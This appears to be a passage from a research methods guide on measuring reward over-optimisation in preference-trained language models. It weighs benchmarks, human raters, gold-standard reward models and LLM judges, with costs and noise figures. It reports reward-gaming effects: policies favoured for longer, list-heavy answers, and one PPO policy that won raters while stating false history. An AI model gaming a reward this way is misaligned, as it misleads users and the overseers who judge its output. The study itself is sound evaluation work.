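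The main limitation of exact scoring is that it covers only narrow tasks. A yes-or-no question about jurisdiction has a right answer, but a summary or a piece of advice has many acceptable versions. For open-ended tasks, exact scores are more useful as a check on whether preference training has damaged other abilities, though a stable benchmark score doesn't show that the policy's summaries or conversations are good. Oh and colleagues found that a Gemma policy judged by their weak reward model lost an average of 12 points of accuracy across seven benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 14 points between seeds. Some runs collapsed while others lost little, so a researcher should run the benchmarks on every seed.

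### Human raters

People are the obvious standard if the question is what people prefer. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's responses with a reference model's on 805 instructions, or about 30 cents per comparison. That is affordable for a few finished models, but an over-optimisation study has many more points to measure. The GPT-4 study by Rafailov and colleagues needed about 80,600 comparisons, which would have cost about $24,000 with human annotators at that rate, or just under $1,000 with simulated annotators at $12 per 1,000. These are 2023 prices for short, general responses, and experts would charge much more.

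Human verdicts are also noisy, as the 66% agreement among crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm suggests. If raters chose the wrong response in a fifth of pairs, detecting a given decline would take almost three times as many comparisons as with error-free raters.

Selecting careful raters reduces this noise, but the selection method also affects the standard. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed most with the researchers' own choices. They later removed one whose agreement with GPT-4 was about 50%, no better than chance. That person may well have been careless, but removing raters for disagreeing with GPT-4 biases any estimate of how often GPT-4 agrees with people. Repeating some comparisons, or including a few with an obvious right choice, would detect careless raters without relying on GPT-4.

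Human raters have biases too. These crowdworkers, like the simulated annotators, preferred longer responses and lists. Raters may also overlook factual mistakes. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model answered that the German people had, while the PPO policy trained on human labels wrote a paragraph of history calling Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. This policy still had a higher human win rate overall than the starting model. The researchers said it was unclear whether training had made responses more accurate. If quality is meant to include accuracy, raters need time and sources to check claims, or the study needs a separate test of facts.

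Human comparisons are most useful once the researcher has narrowed the question. People can compare responses from the apparent peak with those from the end of training, rather than rate every checkpoint. About 1,000 such comparisons, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, would show whether people think the policy got worse between those two checkpoints, but not where the peak lies.

### Choosing a measure

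The measures can also be used to check one another. In an experiment with a constructed gold standard, the researcher knows the true curve and can have an LLM judge score the same checkpoints. If the judge's win rate and the gold reward peak at very different checkpoints, the judge and the gold model must give high scores to different qualities or make different errors on heavily trained policies. If the peaks coincide, the researcher has more reason to trust the same judge in a similar experiment with human labels, where no gold curve exists.

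| Research question | Most suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method over-optimise, and what makes it worse? | Constructed gold standard that supplies both labels and scores | The target may differ from human preferences |
| How does the peak depend on the amount of data or label noise? | Constructed gold standard, with many scored responses | Results may not carry over to human labels |
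| Has training damaged mathematics, factual knowledge or other checkable abilities? | Exact scoring, with missing answers counted separately | Covers only narrow tasks |
| Do people think the final policy is worse than an earlier one? | Human comparisons of the two checkpoints | Cost, noise and raters' own biases |
| Are the policy's claims true? | Checks against sources, by experts where necessary | Slow, and silent on style or usefulness |
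| Which of many runs and checkpoints deserve closer study? | LLM judge's win rate | The judge's errors may change during training |
| Where does a policy trained on human labels start to get worse by human standards? | LLM judge's win rate, with human labels across the curve | The position of the peak remains uncertain |
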